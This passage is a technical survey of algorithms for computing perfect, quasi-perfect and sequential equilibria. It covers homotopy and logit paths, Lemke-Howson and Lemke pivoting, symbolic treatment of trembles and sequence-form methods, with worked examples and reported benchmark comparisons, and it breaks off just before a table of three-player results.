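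In the original procedure, the opponents jointly follow the prior with probability t, so player 1's advantage from playing B is 0.32t. This is positive until t reaches 0, so the path stays at B, even though an equilibrium in which player 1 plays B is not perfect.

In Cao and Dang's variant, player 1 mixes the prior with the current strategy separately for each opponent, replying to (1 − t)xⱼ + tpⱼ for opponent j. Each opponent then slips independently with probability 0.8t, and the advantage of T is

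1.6t − 1.92t².

This is negative at t = 1 but positive once t falls below 5/6. Player 1 therefore switches to T at t = 5/6, and the path ends at a perfect equilibrium. Double slips become rare compared with single slips as t falls, and the original procedure does not account for this.

The mixture (1 − t)xⱼ + tpⱼ is Selten's formula with t as the mistake probability and the prior as the pattern of mistakes. Hou and colleagues use this to prove, for their game-tree version, that every limit of the linear variant is perfect if the prior is totally mixed. The linear variant has no regularisation term to reward mixing, so there is none that could vanish too slowly. But like the original procedure, it can have more than one starting point and a path with kinks. Cao and Dang combine the perturbed game with a quadratic penalty and change variables to get a smooth path from a unique starting point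 to a perfect equilibrium.

For game trees, Hou and colleagues remove the regularisation entirely before they begin to reduce the players' mistakes. As their parameter falls from 2 to 1, the logarithmic regularisation term fades out while the prior keeps its full weight. As it falls from 1 to 0, only the weight on the prior shrinks, and the mistakes vanish with it.

Harsanyi's logarithmic procedure may not end at a perfect equilibrium if η, here a small constant that scales the barrier, is held fixed. The barrier has weight tη, so it shrinks in proportion to t, as the weight on the prior does. With a uniform prior in the running example, the advantage of L is about (0.5 + η)t near the end, and its ratio to the barrier weight tends to (0.5 + η)/η. The path ends with L played with probability 0.860 for η = 0.1 and 0.981 for η = 0.01. The endpoint approaches the perfect equilibrium only as η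 goes to zero, which is the second limit in Harsanyi's definition. Cao and Dang also present a logarithmic variant designed to select a perfect equilibrium, and a simplicial variant that divides the strategy space into small cells and follows a piecewise linear approximation of the path.

### What the other constructions guarantee

Earlier smooth-path methods for reaching a perfect equilibrium gave weaker guarantees. Chen and Dang (2020), in *An extension of quantal response equilibrium and determination of perfect equilibrium*, extended the logit model to a perturbed game. Their path starts from any totally mixed profile, but according to Hou and colleagues, the proof that it leads to a perfect equilibrium depends on a specific assumption about the payoff functions. The later model by Cao and colleagues selects an exact perfect equilibrium.

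*A differentiable homotopy method to compute perfect equilibria* (Chen and Dang, 2019) adds a convex quadratic penalty to the game instead of an entropy term. Hou and colleagues class it as a method for approximating perfect equilibria and reserve "exact" for the later variants of the logit, tracing and Nash-map methods. "Exact" here describes the limit of the path, but a program always stops at some positive t, so it returns an approximation with any of these methods.

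The remaining exact variant, by Cao, Dang and their co-workers, builds on the mapping in Nash's existence proof. That mapping shifts probability towards pure strategies that earn more than the player's current mixture, and its fixed points are the Nash equilibria. In the variant, each player solves a strictly convex quadratic problem against a given profile, and the resulting equations define smooth paths from any totally mixed starting profile to a perfect equilibrium.

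A quadratic term of any weight leaves the equilibria unchanged if it is centred on each player's current strategy. Suppose each player maximises payoff minus half the squared distance from their own current strategy. If the current strategy is a best reply, it also maximises this objective, because its penalty is zero. If a better reply exists, a small step towards it raises the payoff in proportion to the step, while the penalty grows only with the step's square, so the player moves. The fixed points are therefore exactly the equilibria of the game without the quadratic term. In the running example with mistake probability ε, the term makes player 2 raise the probability of L by ε/2 at each reply until it reaches its maximum, so no mixture with R is a fixed point. Hou and colleagues use a term of this kind in proving that a connected set of solutions joins the start of their path to its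 end. An entropy term with fixed reference weights lacks this property because it keeps pulling players back to the same point, so it must vanish by the end of the path.

The barrier approach also works beyond one-shot games, including in stochastic games, where play moves between states with probabilities that depend on the players' choices. Li, Dang and Herings (2024), in *Computing perfect stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, extend perfection to stationary equilibria, in which strategies depend only on the current state. They add vanishing logarithmic barriers to the payoffs and prove that a smooth path leads from any totally mixed profile to a perfect stationary equilibrium. Their tests include models of dynamic oligopoly and legislative voting.

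### Numerical comparisons

Guaranteeing that a path ends at a perfect equilibrium need not make it much harder to follow. In Chen and Dang's numerical examples, the extended logit path performed about as well as the ordinary one. Their penalty method clearly outperformed a simplicial method, especially on large problems, as one would expect, since only the penalty method can use derivatives.

Hou ran the normal-form version of the perturbed logit method on random three-player games derived from game trees, with payoffs drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. Each run started from a random totally mixed profile and counted as successful once t fell below 10⁻⁴. At that point c(t) is below 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰, which standard floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Hou therefore rewrote the equations without logarithms or fractions, so that they remain defined even when c rounds to zero.

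On trees five moves deep with two actions at each decision, the normal-form method succeeded in 19 of 20 games, with a median of 314 steps and 340 seconds. A version that works directly on the tree followed an equivalent path in a median of about 8 seconds. On trees six moves deep, the normal-form method exceeded its limit on steps or time in all 20 games. The perturbed path still exists in those games and leads to a perfect equilibrium, but the number of complete plans in the normal form grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

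## Exact pivoting methods for two-player games

The methods described so far approximate a curve and stop at some small positive t. In two-player games, some paths consist of straight segments, so a program can compute every corner exactly and reach the endpoint.

### Why the paths are straight

In a two-player game, the expected payoff of each of a player's choices is a sum of the other player's probabilities with fixed weights. With three players, expected payoffs contain products of probabilities, which make the path curve.

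In equilibrium, every choice has either zero probability or zero shortfall, where the shortfall is the gap between its payoff and the best available one. Von Stengel (2002), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, writes this as a linear complementarity problem, a set of linear equations and inequalities plus the condition that at least one member of each probability and shortfall pair is zero. Once we choose which member of each pair is zero, only linear equations remain. If an alteration of size t enters these equations linearly, it adds one unknown, so the solutions form a straight line. Bonuses and lower bounds on probabilities enter linearly, but entropy and logarithmic barriers do not.

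A segment ends when another probability or shortfall reaches zero. The method then holds that variable at zero and lets its partner grow, which starts a new segment. This exchange is a pivot, the operation the simplex method uses in linear programming to maximise a linear function under linear constraints.

### The Lemke-Howson algorithm

Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson published the best-known pivoting algorithm for games in 1964. Herings and Peeters apply it to this game:

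| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| B | 1, 4 | 4, 0 |

Lloyd Shapley's version of the algorithm labels each strategy with the player's own unused choices and the opponent's best replies. The pure strategy T has the labels B, which player 1 doesn't use, and R, player 2's best reply to T. If player 1 plays T with probability 2/3, player 2 is indifferent between L and R, so this mixture has both as labels. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when all four labels appear, because every choice is then unused or a best reply.

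The algorithm starts from an artificial pair (0, 0), in which neither player uses any choice, so all labels are present. It drops one label, here T, by moving player 1 to the neighbouring vertex that keeps label B. This move brings in a label that player 2's strategy already has. The algorithm drops the duplicate from player 2's strategy, which may create another duplicate, and continues until T reappears.

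| Step | Player 1 | Labels | Player 2 | Labels | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | T, B | 0 | L, R | none |
| 1 | T | B, R | 0 | L, R | R |
| 2 | T | B, R | R | L, B | B |
| 3 | (2/3, 1/3) | L, R | R | L, B | L |
| 4 | (2/3, 1/3) | L, R | (3/4, 1/4) | T, B | none |

The last row is the game's only equilibrium, ((2/3, 1/3), (3/4, 1/4)).

The algorithm cannot cycle. A pair of vertices that lacks only the label T has exactly one duplicate label, and dropping that label from one strategy or the other leads to the pair's two neighbours. The algorithm arrives from one neighbour and moves to the other, so it could return to an earlier pair only if that pair had a third neighbour. Since there are finitely many pairs, the path must end, and it can only end at an equilibrium. In the worst case, the path is exponentially long.

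Herings and Peeters also describe the algorithm as a homotopy, following an interpretation by Robert Wilson. Suppose player 1 receives a bonus b for playing T, and player 2 plays L with probability y. T then earns 1 + y + b and B earns 4 − 3y. While b is above 3, the pair (T, R) is an equilibrium. At b = 3, player 1 is indifferent and moves from T to the mixture (2/3, 1/3), which makes player 2 indifferent too. After that, y = (3 − b)/4, which rises to 3/4 as b falls to 0.

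A shrinking bonus guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. In the running example, a bonus for R leads to the imperfect equilibrium (T, R), just as a small extra payoff at (T, R) did in the first section. In 1992, Wilson changed how the algorithm handles ties so that it reaches a perfect equilibrium.

### Starting anywhere

*A Procedure for Finding Nash Equilibria in Bi-Matrix Games* (van den Elzen and Talman, 1991) gives an algorithm that can start from almost any pair of mixed strategies v. At t = 1 both players must play v. For smaller t, each choice a must have probability at least t·v(a), and the players put their remaining probability on best replies. Every point on the path is thus an equilibrium of a perturbed game, and for almost every game the path is the same as the linear tracing path with v as the prior.

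Herings and Peeters start the algorithm at ((4/5, 1/5), (2/5, 3/5)) in the same game. The best replies there are B and R.

| t | Probability of T | Probability of L | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | 2/5 | Both players shift towards B and R |
| 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Player 2 is indifferent and shifts to L |
| 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | R is at its lower bound, so t falls again |
| 5/12 | 1/3 | 3/4 | Player 1 is indifferent and shifts to T |
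| 5/12 | 2/3 | 3/4 | Both players are indifferent |

The last row is again the equilibrium. It remains a solution for every smaller t because the lower bounds only loosen, so the program can stop there.

If v is totally mixed, the algorithm ends at a perfect equilibrium. When it stops at a positive t, as here, the equilibrium is totally mixed and therefore perfect. Otherwise t falls to zero along the last segment. Every profile on that segment before its endpoint is totally mixed, and any choice with more than its minimum probability is a best reply to it. Near the endpoint, every choice that the final equilibrium uses has more than its minimum probability. The final strategies are therefore best replies to totally mixed profiles arbitrarily close to them, which is Selten's condition.

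In the running example, any totally mixed start leads to (T, L) in one segment, because B has positive probability until the end, which breaks player 2's tie. If v gave B zero probability, player 2 would be indifferent from the start and the guarantee would no longer hold. Van den Elzen and Talman illustrate the result with a similar game that has a line segment of imperfect equilibria and one perfect equilibrium. Their algorithm finds the perfect one from every start in the interior of the strategy space.

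Choosing the starting point freely also makes more equilibria reachable. In one equilibrium of a three-by-three game of Shapley's, both players use their first two choices with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Lemke-Howson cannot reach this equilibrium, whichever label it drops first. Van den Elzen and Talman's algorithm reaches it in one step if both players start with their second choice. But in their tests on games with 4 to 16 choices per player, Lemke-Howson needed fewer pivots overall, especially in the smaller games.

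### Game trees

In *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002) applied the 1991 algorithm to the sequence form, which describes a player's strategy by the probabilities of sequences of moves. This avoids listing every complete plan in a game tree. They noticed that the algorithm is a special case of Lemke's general method for linear complementarity problems (1965). Lemke's method adds one artificial variable to make the problem easy to solve, then pivots until that variable is zero. If the artificial variable's coefficients encode the starting strategies, it plays the role of t.

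If the starting point is totally mixed, the resulting equilibrium is perfect in the normal form, though not necessarily in Selten's sense for game trees. The program must stop as soon as t can reach zero. In an example from von Stengel and colleagues, t falls from 1 to 9/16, rises to 60/77 and then falls to 0, at an equilibrium where one of player 2's moves has probability 1. The last pivot involves a tie, and a standard tie-breaking rule would carry the program on to another equilibrium, in which that move has probability 1/12.

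The ties that game trees produce also occur in the sequence form. A program must recognise them exactly, and Lemke's method is also unstable with rounded numbers. Von Stengel and colleagues therefore used integers of unlimited length. They tested trees with two choices at each decision and random payoffs, on a 400 MHz computer, and compared the sequence form with a normal form that merges equivalent plans:

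| Moves from root to leaf | Nodes in the tree | Normal form | Sequence form | Pivots in the sequence form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 127 | 0.71 s | 0.89 s | 94 |
| 7 | 255 | 25.4 s | 6.0 s | 192 |
| 8 | 511 | too large | 49.8 s | 398 |
| 9 | 1,023 | too large | 464 s | 984 |

Doubling the tree roughly doubles the number of pivots, and each pivot takes more computation. On the largest trees, 100 different starts led on average to 99 different equilibria but only 22 different outcomes. Equilibria with the same outcome differed only in moves that play never reached.

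The algorithm can also use known equilibria to look for others. For a given start, the equations have further curves that typically join the remaining equilibria in pairs. If another start leads to a second equilibrium, the algorithm can return to the equations for the first start and follow a curve from the second equilibrium to a third.

### Keeping ε as a symbol

One can solve the perturbed games for all small perturbations at once, instead of following them as t shrinks. Suppose every choice must have probability at least ε. Then for each choice, either the shortfall or the excess of its probability over ε is zero. A basis is a list of the variables that may be nonzero. Once we fix the basis, the linear equations determine every variable as a polynomial in ε.

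For small enough positive ε, a polynomial in ε has the same sign as its first nonzero coefficient, counting from the lowest power. For instance, 2ε − 500ε² is positive whenever 0 < ε < 0.004. A program can therefore check whether a basis satisfies all the inequalities by comparing coefficients, without choosing a number for ε.

In the running example, T is always player 1's best reply, so T has an excess of 1 − 2ε and B has a shortfall of 1 and probability ε. Player 2 cannot put both choices above the minimum, because L earns ε and R earns 0. This leaves two candidates:

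| Player 2's preferred choice | Its excess over ε | Shortfall of the other choice | Valid for small ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 − 2ε | ε | yes |
| R | 1 − 2ε | −ε | no |

At ε = 0 both candidates satisfy every inequality, so (T, L) and (T, R) are both Nash equilibria. For any positive ε, the candidate with R fails because it would require a negative shortfall. Setting ε to zero in the remaining solution gives (T, L).

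### Quasi-perfect equilibria

Standard solvers do return implausible equilibria of this kind. In *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, Miltersen and Sørensen describe a game in which player 1 may offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 has no reason to make the offer. A linear-programming solver in Gambit returned an equilibrium in which player 2, if asked, always guesses that it is, which is correct with probability 1/52.

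Their remedy is to compute a quasi-perfect equilibrium, a refinement for game trees that van Damme introduced in 1984. At every information set, the player must play optimally from there on, assuming that opponents may still make mistakes but that the player will not. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential and also perfect in the normal form.

Selten's perfect equilibrium for game trees also lets players worry about their own future mistakes, which can lead them to choose a weakly dominated strategy. In a game by Jean-François Mertens, two players vote on which of them should perform an effortless task, and both gain if that person performs it correctly. In the only quasi-perfect equilibrium, each votes for themselves and would do the task correctly. In every equilibrium that is perfect in Selten's sense, at least one player fears their own mistake at least as much as the other's and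 votes for the other.

Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, find a quasi-perfect equilibrium by requiring every sequence of k moves by a player to have probability at least εᵏ. Suppose a player can stop and get 0, or continue to a second move where the right choice also pays 0 and the wrong one pays −1. If each move has a minimum probability of ε, continuing risks a mistake, so the player stops. If the bounds are on sequences instead, continuing and then choosing wrongly has probability ε² whatever the player intends at the first move, so the player is indifferent between stopping and continuing, as a quasi-perfect equilibrium allows.

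With these bounds, the constants in the linear complementarity problem become polynomials in ε, and Lemke's method can solve the problem while treating ε as a symbol. Ties may still occur, and breaking them requires a second perturbation. Miltersen and Sørensen use higher powers of ε in this perturbation than any in the game's own bounds, so it cannot override the mistakes that define the refinement. They remove it from the final solution.

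The probability of a move at an information set is the probability of the sequence ending with that move, divided by the probability of the sequence leading to the information set. This division has to come before ε is taken to zero. For example, if the two probabilities are ε − ε² and ε, their ratio is 1 − ε, which tends to 1. Setting ε to zero first would give 0/0 and leave the player's behaviour there undefined.

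In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a linear program replaces the complementarity problem. On a three-card poker game with 91 positions, Miltersen and Sørensen's first program took 6 seconds with exact fractions, while Gambit took 75 seconds to follow the logit path with rounded arithmetic.

### Why a fixed ε is risky

It seems simpler to choose a small number for ε and solve the perturbed game once. But suppose that L gives player 2 one unit more than R after a single mistake by player 1, and R gives 1,000 units more than L after a sequence of two mistakes. With probabilities of ε and ε² for these mistakes, the advantage of L is

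ε − 1,000ε².

This is positive only for ε below 0.001. At ε = 0.01 it is −0.09, so the solver chooses R, although L is better for all sufficiently small ε.

Miltersen and Sørensen derive a value that is always small enough for a zero-sum game. If the linear program has n equations and no coefficient larger than V in absolute value, it is

ε* = ½ · n^(−n−1) · V^(−2n−1).

For n = 10 and V = 10, this is already 5 × 10⁻³³. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it rounds 1 − ε* to 1. Exact fractions avoid this error, but every pivot then involves extremely long numbers. The formula still shows that the number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the game, so a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a zero-sum game can be found in polynomial time.

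In *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018) showed how to use much larger values of ε. Their algorithm solves the linear program at a moderate ε and tests whether the resulting basis remains optimal for all smaller positive values. The test expands the basic variables and the optimality conditions as power series in ε and checks the sign of each series' first nonzero coefficient. If the basis fails, the algorithm halves ε and tries again. In the example above, the test rejects R at ε = 0.01 because L's shortfall is −ε + 1,000ε², whose first nonzero coefficient is negative. Once a basis passes, the algorithm computes the exact limit as ε goes to zero, so the size of ε introduces no error.

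They compared the methods on Leduc poker, a small poker game with a variable number of card ranks, and Goofspiel, a bidding card game. The last three columns give the time to find a quasi-perfect equilibrium:

| Game | Nodes in the tree | Nash equilibrium | Symbolic ε | Prescribed tiny ε | Halving and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 3 ranks | 1,936 | 0.06 s | 36 min | 37 s | 2.4 s |
| Leduc, 5 ranks | 9,376 | 0.4 s | over 6 h | 28 min | 7 s |
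| Leduc, 9 ranks | 55,216 | 4.9 s | over 6 h | over 6 h | 52 s |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 54,421 | 61 s | over 6 h | over 6 h | 3.4 min |

For Leduc with five ranks, the prescribed value was about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³, but the new algorithm stopped at 1/2,560. It never needed a value below 10⁻⁶, even in the largest games. Farina and colleagues still used exact fractions below 1/500, because they found that their floating-point solver would eventually fail there. The symbolic method was slow because each pivot compares polynomials and because the method cannot easily start from a known Nash equilibrium.

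The same algorithm computes Selten's perfect equilibria for game trees, taking 2.5 minutes for the Goofspiel game and 23 minutes for Leduc with nine ranks. It relies on linear programming and therefore covers only zero-sum games. For other two-player games, Miltersen and Sørensen's symbolic version of Lemke's method finds a quasi-perfect equilibrium, but without a polynomial bound on the number of pivots.

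## Games played in sequence

Pivoting depends on a linearity that is lost in games with three or more players, so those games need curved paths. Game trees create two difficulties for these paths. First, an equilibrium should be sensible even at points that play never reaches, but a player's choice there has almost no effect on the overall expected payoff. Second, the number of complete plans tends to grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

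### Mistakes in plans and mistakes in moves

In a game tree, each move leads to another decision, a chance event or an ending with payoffs. A behaviour strategy assigns a probability to each available move at each of a player's information sets. A pure strategy in the normal form names one move for each information set, and a mixed strategy randomises over pure strategies before play begins. Under perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they knew or did, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same endings with the same probabilities.

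This equivalence does not extend to mistakes. In a tree, Selten's trembles occur independently at each information set, but in the normal form a tremble replaces one whole plan with another. Suppose player 1 first chooses D or A, and D ends the game with payoffs (2, 0). After A, player 2 chooses c or d, and c ends the game with payoffs (1, 1). After d, player 1 chooses a for (3, 2) or b for (0, 0).

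At the last move, a is better for player 1, so player 2 should choose d and player 1 should begin with A. Independent trembles lead to this result because b is always a rare mistake. In the normal form, player 1's plans are D, Aa and Ab. If player 1 intends D but slips into Ab more often than into Aa, player 2's best reply is c, and D is then best for player 1. The pair (D, c) is therefore normal-form perfect but not subgame perfect.

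Conversely, in the voting game described earlier, players who fear their own later mistakes choose weakly dominated strategies, which normal-form perfection excludes. Neither set of perfect equilibria therefore contains the other, as Hou and colleagues note. They favour the normal-form version because it excludes dominated strategies, and they cite Kohlberg and Mertens's argument that the reduced normal form contains everything relevant to a decision. The reduced form merges plans that differ only at information sets that the plan itself rules out. The pair (D, c) shows a drawback of using the normal form, since player 2 may expect someone who has just played A to follow it with a bad move.

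### Logit choice at each information set

McKelvey and Palfrey extended their logit model to game trees in 1998. In an agent quantal response equilibrium, a separate agent chooses for the player at each information set. All of a player's agents share the same payoffs, but they make their errors independently. The probability of move a at information set I is

β(a) = exp(λu(a | I)) / Z,

where u(a | I) is the player's expected payoff from a, given that play has reached I, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Every move has positive probability, so Bayes' rule always determines the beliefs behind this payoff.

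The running example shows the effect of conditioning on I, since its payoff table fits two trees. In one, player 2 moves only after B, and L is worth one unit more than R whenever player 2 has to choose. In the other, player 2 moves without seeing player 1's choice, and the expected advantage of L over R is only the probability of B.

| λ | Probability of L if player 2 moves only after B | If player 2 moves without seeing player 1's choice |
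|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.559 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.508 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.5001 |

In the first tree, the path ends at (T, L). In the second, it ends at T with an even mixture of L and R, which is where the ordinary logit path ends in both trees. In the second tree, this equilibrium is sequential but not perfect.

Cao and Dang characterise sequential equilibrium in a way that explains why agent logit limits have this property. They use two tolerances, γ for payoffs and ε for probabilities. An assessment is ε-perfect γ-sequential if its strategies are totally mixed, its beliefs follow from Bayes' rule, and every move that earns more than γ less than another move at the same information set has probability at most ε. Cao and Dang let ε go to zero with γ fixed, then let γ go to zero, and prove that the limits are exactly the sequential equilibria of Kreps and Wilson.

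In an agent logit equilibrium, a move that is worse by more than γ has probability below exp(−λγ). The equilibrium therefore satisfies the definition with ε = exp(−λγ), which vanishes as λ grows for any γ > 0. Every limit is a sequential equilibrium. Selten's perfection for trees requires the same condition with γ = 0, so a move must be rare if it is worse by any amount. Logit choice does not guarantee this, as the second tree shows.

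The definition compares moves at one information set at a time, whereas sequential rationality also covers changes of strategy at several information sets at once. Cao and Dang show that the local comparison is enough when beliefs are consistent. If a player's later moves are already optimal, only the current move needs checking, so one can work back from the end of the tree.

### Beliefs at the end of the path

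Cao and Dang apply their definition to a three-player game known as Selten's horse. Player 1 chooses C or D. After C, player 2 chooses c, which ends the game with 1 for everyone, or d. Player 3 moves after D and after C followed by d, without knowing which of these happened. The payoffs are then as follows:

| Moves before player 3's choice | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C, then d | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

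The profile (D, c, L) is a Nash equilibrium, but player 2 would get 4 from d if player 1 chose C. To find the sequential equilibria, suppose first that d is better than c for player 2 by more than γ. Then L has probability above 1/4, player 2 rarely chooses c, and player 1 prefers C and so rarely chooses D. Player 3 therefore concludes that C and d have occurred and chooses R, which contradicts L having probability above 1/4. In the remaining cases, players 1 and 2 choose C and c, and L has probability at most 1/4. Player 3 must assign D a probability of at most 1/3, and exactly 1/3 if L has positive probability.

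The agent logit path selects one member of this family. Let z be the probability of L. For large λ, player 1 loses about 1 − 3z by choosing D and player 2 loses 1 − 4z by choosing d, so the second mistake is exp(λz) times as likely as the first. Along the path, λz tends to ln 2, so d becomes twice as likely as D and player 3's belief in D tends to 1/3. If λz tended to zero, the two mistakes would become equally likely and player 3 would strongly prefer L, which contradicts z being small. Nor can λz grow without bound, because player 3 would then attribute any move to d, and the probability of L would vanish exponentially, taking λz to zero.

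The path therefore ends at (C, c, R), but the probability of L falls only in proportion to 1/λ. At λ = 100 it is still about 0.008, while the probabilities of D and d are already negligible. A program that stops at a finite λ can have a noticeable error even when the path ends at pure strategies.

### Computing a sequential equilibrium

Turocy (2010), in *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, describes an algorithm that follows these equilibria numerically. It uses the logarithms of the move probabilities as its unknowns. With v(a) = ln β(a), the logit condition for two moves at the same information set is

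v(a) − v(b) = λ[u(a | I) − u(b | I)].

Another equation makes the probabilities add up to one. Logarithms matter because beliefs depend on ratios of tiny probabilities. At λ = 1,000, a move whose expected payoff is one unit below the best move's has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which floating-point arithmetic normally rounds to zero. Its natural logarithm is about −1,000, which is easy to store, and the ratio of two such probabilities can be computed from the difference between their logarithms.

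As λ grows, however, the logarithms of vanishing probabilities go to minus infinity, so the path is unbounded in these variables. Cao and Dang construct an alternative that stays bounded. At information set I, which play reaches with probability ω, the player maximises

(1 − t)ω Σ β(a)u(a | I) − tω Σ β(a) ln(β(a)/β⁰(a)).

Here β⁰ is any totally mixed starting strategy, and the payoffs and ω are calculated with small trembles added to the strategies. Dividing by ω shows that this is again logit choice with reference weights β⁰ and λ = (1 − t)/t. Without the factor ω on the entropy term, the payoff term would shrink at rarely reached information sets while the entropy term kept its full size, and the player would choose almost at random there.

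At t = 1, every player uses β⁰. For almost every small shift of the equations, a smooth path leads from this starting point to a sequential equilibrium. The endpoint may not be a perfect equilibrium, because the entropy weight and the trembles shrink together.

Cao and Dang compared the methods on two games that each have a unique sequential equilibrium:

| Probability | Exact | Gambit | Turocy's equations | Entropy path |
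|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game, player 1 | 0.285714 | 0.284830 | 0.284789 | 0.285710 |
| First game, player 2 | 0.125000 | 0.125367 | 0.125384 | 0.125000 |
| Second game, player 1 | 0.666667 | 0.666252 | 0.665893 | 0.666654 |
| Second game, player 2 | 0.666667 | 0.667079 | 0.667433 | 0.666660 |

They conclude that the older method has difficulty reaching the desired accuracy. But when an equilibrium involves mixing, the logit error is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so the result depends on where each program stops. The entropy path continued until t was below 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to λ of about 100,000. The comparison doesn't give the values of λ at which the other two programs stopped, so it can't show whether the difference in accuracy comes from the equations or the stopping points.

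Cao and Dang also tested two numerical versions of their path on random games, ten of each size. The faster version removes fractions by multiplying each equation by a transformed probability. In games with three players, who had 2, 25 and 25 moves respectively at each information set, it took 189 seconds on average, compared with 462 for the other version. In games with two players, who had 43 and 85 information sets with two moves at each, the averages were 681 and 2,093 seconds. The faster version also needed fewer steps on average in every setting. In one setting, however, its reported average is 150.56 steps. Step counts are whole numbers, so nine runs could give that average but ten could not, and the averages probably leave out some runs. The experiments did not include Turocy's method, so they don't show which approach is faster on large trees.

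### The sequence form

Normal-form perfection concerns whole plans, and a player with k information sets and two moves at each can have 2ᵏ plans. Merging equivalent plans reduces this number when an early move rules out later decisions, but not when the information sets are parallel, as when a card player might hold any of several hands, because a plan must specify a move for every hand.

The sequence form avoids this list. A sequence consists of the moves that a player makes on the way to some point in the tree, and the empty sequence contains no moves. Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, works through a game from von Stengel and colleagues. Player 1 chooses L, or chooses R and then S or T. Player 2 has one information set with moves a and b, and another with moves d and f. L leads to the first and T to the second,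 while S leads to either with probability 1/2. The payoffs for pairs of sequences are:

| | L | RS | RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11, 3 | 0, 0 | – |
| b | 3, 0 | 0, 5 | – |
| d | – | 0, 2 | 6, 0 |
| f | – | 12, 0 | 0, 1 |

A dash marks a pair that never leads to an ending. The payoffs after S already include the factor of 1/2 from chance. In the normal form, the payoffs for player 1's plan RS against player 2's plan bd are the sum of two cells, (0, 5) + (0, 2) = (0, 7).

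A realisation plan r gives each sequence the probability that the player makes all its moves if the opponents and chance allow it. The empty sequence has probability 1, and at each information set the probability of the sequence leading there is divided among its extensions. For player 1 these conditions are

r(L) + r(R) = 1 and r(RS) + r(RT) = r(R),

and for player 2 they are r(a) + r(b) = 1 and r(d) + r(f) = 1. All the conditions are linear. In one equilibrium, player 1 uses RS with probability 1/3 and RT with 2/3, while player 2 always chooses b at the first information set and chooses d with probability 2/3 at the second. Player 1's expected payoff is then 12 · 1/3 · 1/3 + 6 · 2/3 · 2/3 = 4.

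In this game, player 2 has four plans and four non-empty sequences, so the sequence form is no smaller for player 2. With 20 parallel information sets and two moves at each, player 2 would have over a million plans but only 40 non-empty sequences.

### Entropy over plans and over sequences

Different mixtures of plans can have the same realisation plan. If player 2 plays ad and bf with probability 1/2 each, the realisation plan r gives probability 1/2 to each of a, b, d and f. An even mixture of all four plans gives the same r. The two mixtures have the same expected payoffs but different entropies, so following the perturbed logit path in sequence form requires knowing which mixture the logit rule selects.

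Hou and colleagues solve this problem for games with any number of players. The payoff of a plan is a sum of contributions from its sequences, and the exponential turns this sum into a product. If the reference profile is also a product of independent choices at the information sets, so is the logit reply. The probability of a plan is then the product of r(Ia)/r(I) over the moves it specifies, where r(I) is the probability of the sequence leading to information set I and r(Ia) is the probability of that sequence followed by move a.

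The logarithm of this product is again a sum. Collecting the terms for each move turns the relative entropy over plans into

Σ r(Ia) ln{[r(Ia)/r(I)] / [r⁰(Ia)/r⁰(I)]},

where the sum runs over all the player's information sets and moves, and r⁰ is the starting realisation plan. This expression is the relative dilated entropy. It measures the entropy of the choice at each information set and weights it by the probability that the player's own moves lead there.

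For example, an even mixture of player 1's plans L, RS and RT has entropy ln 3, or 1.099. In the tree, this means choosing R with probability 2/3 and then choosing evenly between S and T. The first choice has entropy 0.637 and the second has 0.693, which add up to 1.099 when the second is weighted by 2/3. An agent logit path starts with R at probability 1/2 instead, so the two kinds of logit path start at different points.

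The weights also explain why the paths can end differently. In dilated entropy they depend only on the player's own moves, whereas Cao and Dang weight entropy by the full probability of reaching an information set, including the moves of opponents and chance. If opponents rarely let play reach a point, dilated entropy still fully rewards mixing there, while the player's choice has little effect on the expected payoff. This is why, in the running example, the normal-form logit path leaves player 2 undecided even when player 2 moves only after B. To reach a perfect equilibrium, the method needs deliberate trembles and an entropy weight that vanishes much faster than the trembles, as in the perturbed logit model.

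The tremble on a sequence is the sum of the trembles on all plans that contain it. For example, if each of ad, af, bd and bf has a tremble of 0.01, each of a, b, d and f has a tremble of 0.02. The equations then have one unknown for each non-empty sequence and one multiplier for each information set. Hou and colleagues prove that the solutions of these equations correspond exactly to the perturbed logit equilibria of the normal form. Their smooth path, whose existence proof appears above, leads from any totally mixed realisation plan to a normal-form perfect equilibrium. The same equations trace the ordinary logit path when there are no trembles and the reference is an even mixture of plans.

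Hou and colleagues' 2025 barrier method also works with sequences. Its parameter falls from 2 to 0 in two stages. The first stage fixes a unique starting point and moves from auxiliary strategies to realisation plans. In the second, the barriers keep every sequence probability positive while the trembles vanish. A positive realisation plan determines a behaviour strategy because no ratio r(Ia)/r(I) has a zero denominator.

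### How large a tree the paths can handle

In their 2026 experiments, Hou and colleagues compared the normal-form path with two versions of the sequence-form path. The first version uses dilated entropy directly. The second merges the terms that contain the same logarithm, which leaves

Σ (1 − m(w)) r(w) ln(r(w)/r⁰(w)),

where m(w) is the number of the player's own information sets that come immediately after sequence w. Some coefficients can be negative, but the sum equals the dilated entropy for every valid realisation plan. Both versions therefore have the same solutions, though a computer may find one set of equations harder to solve than the other.

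Each setting had 20 random games, with the same payoff range and success criterion as the normal-form runs described earlier. The results with three players were:

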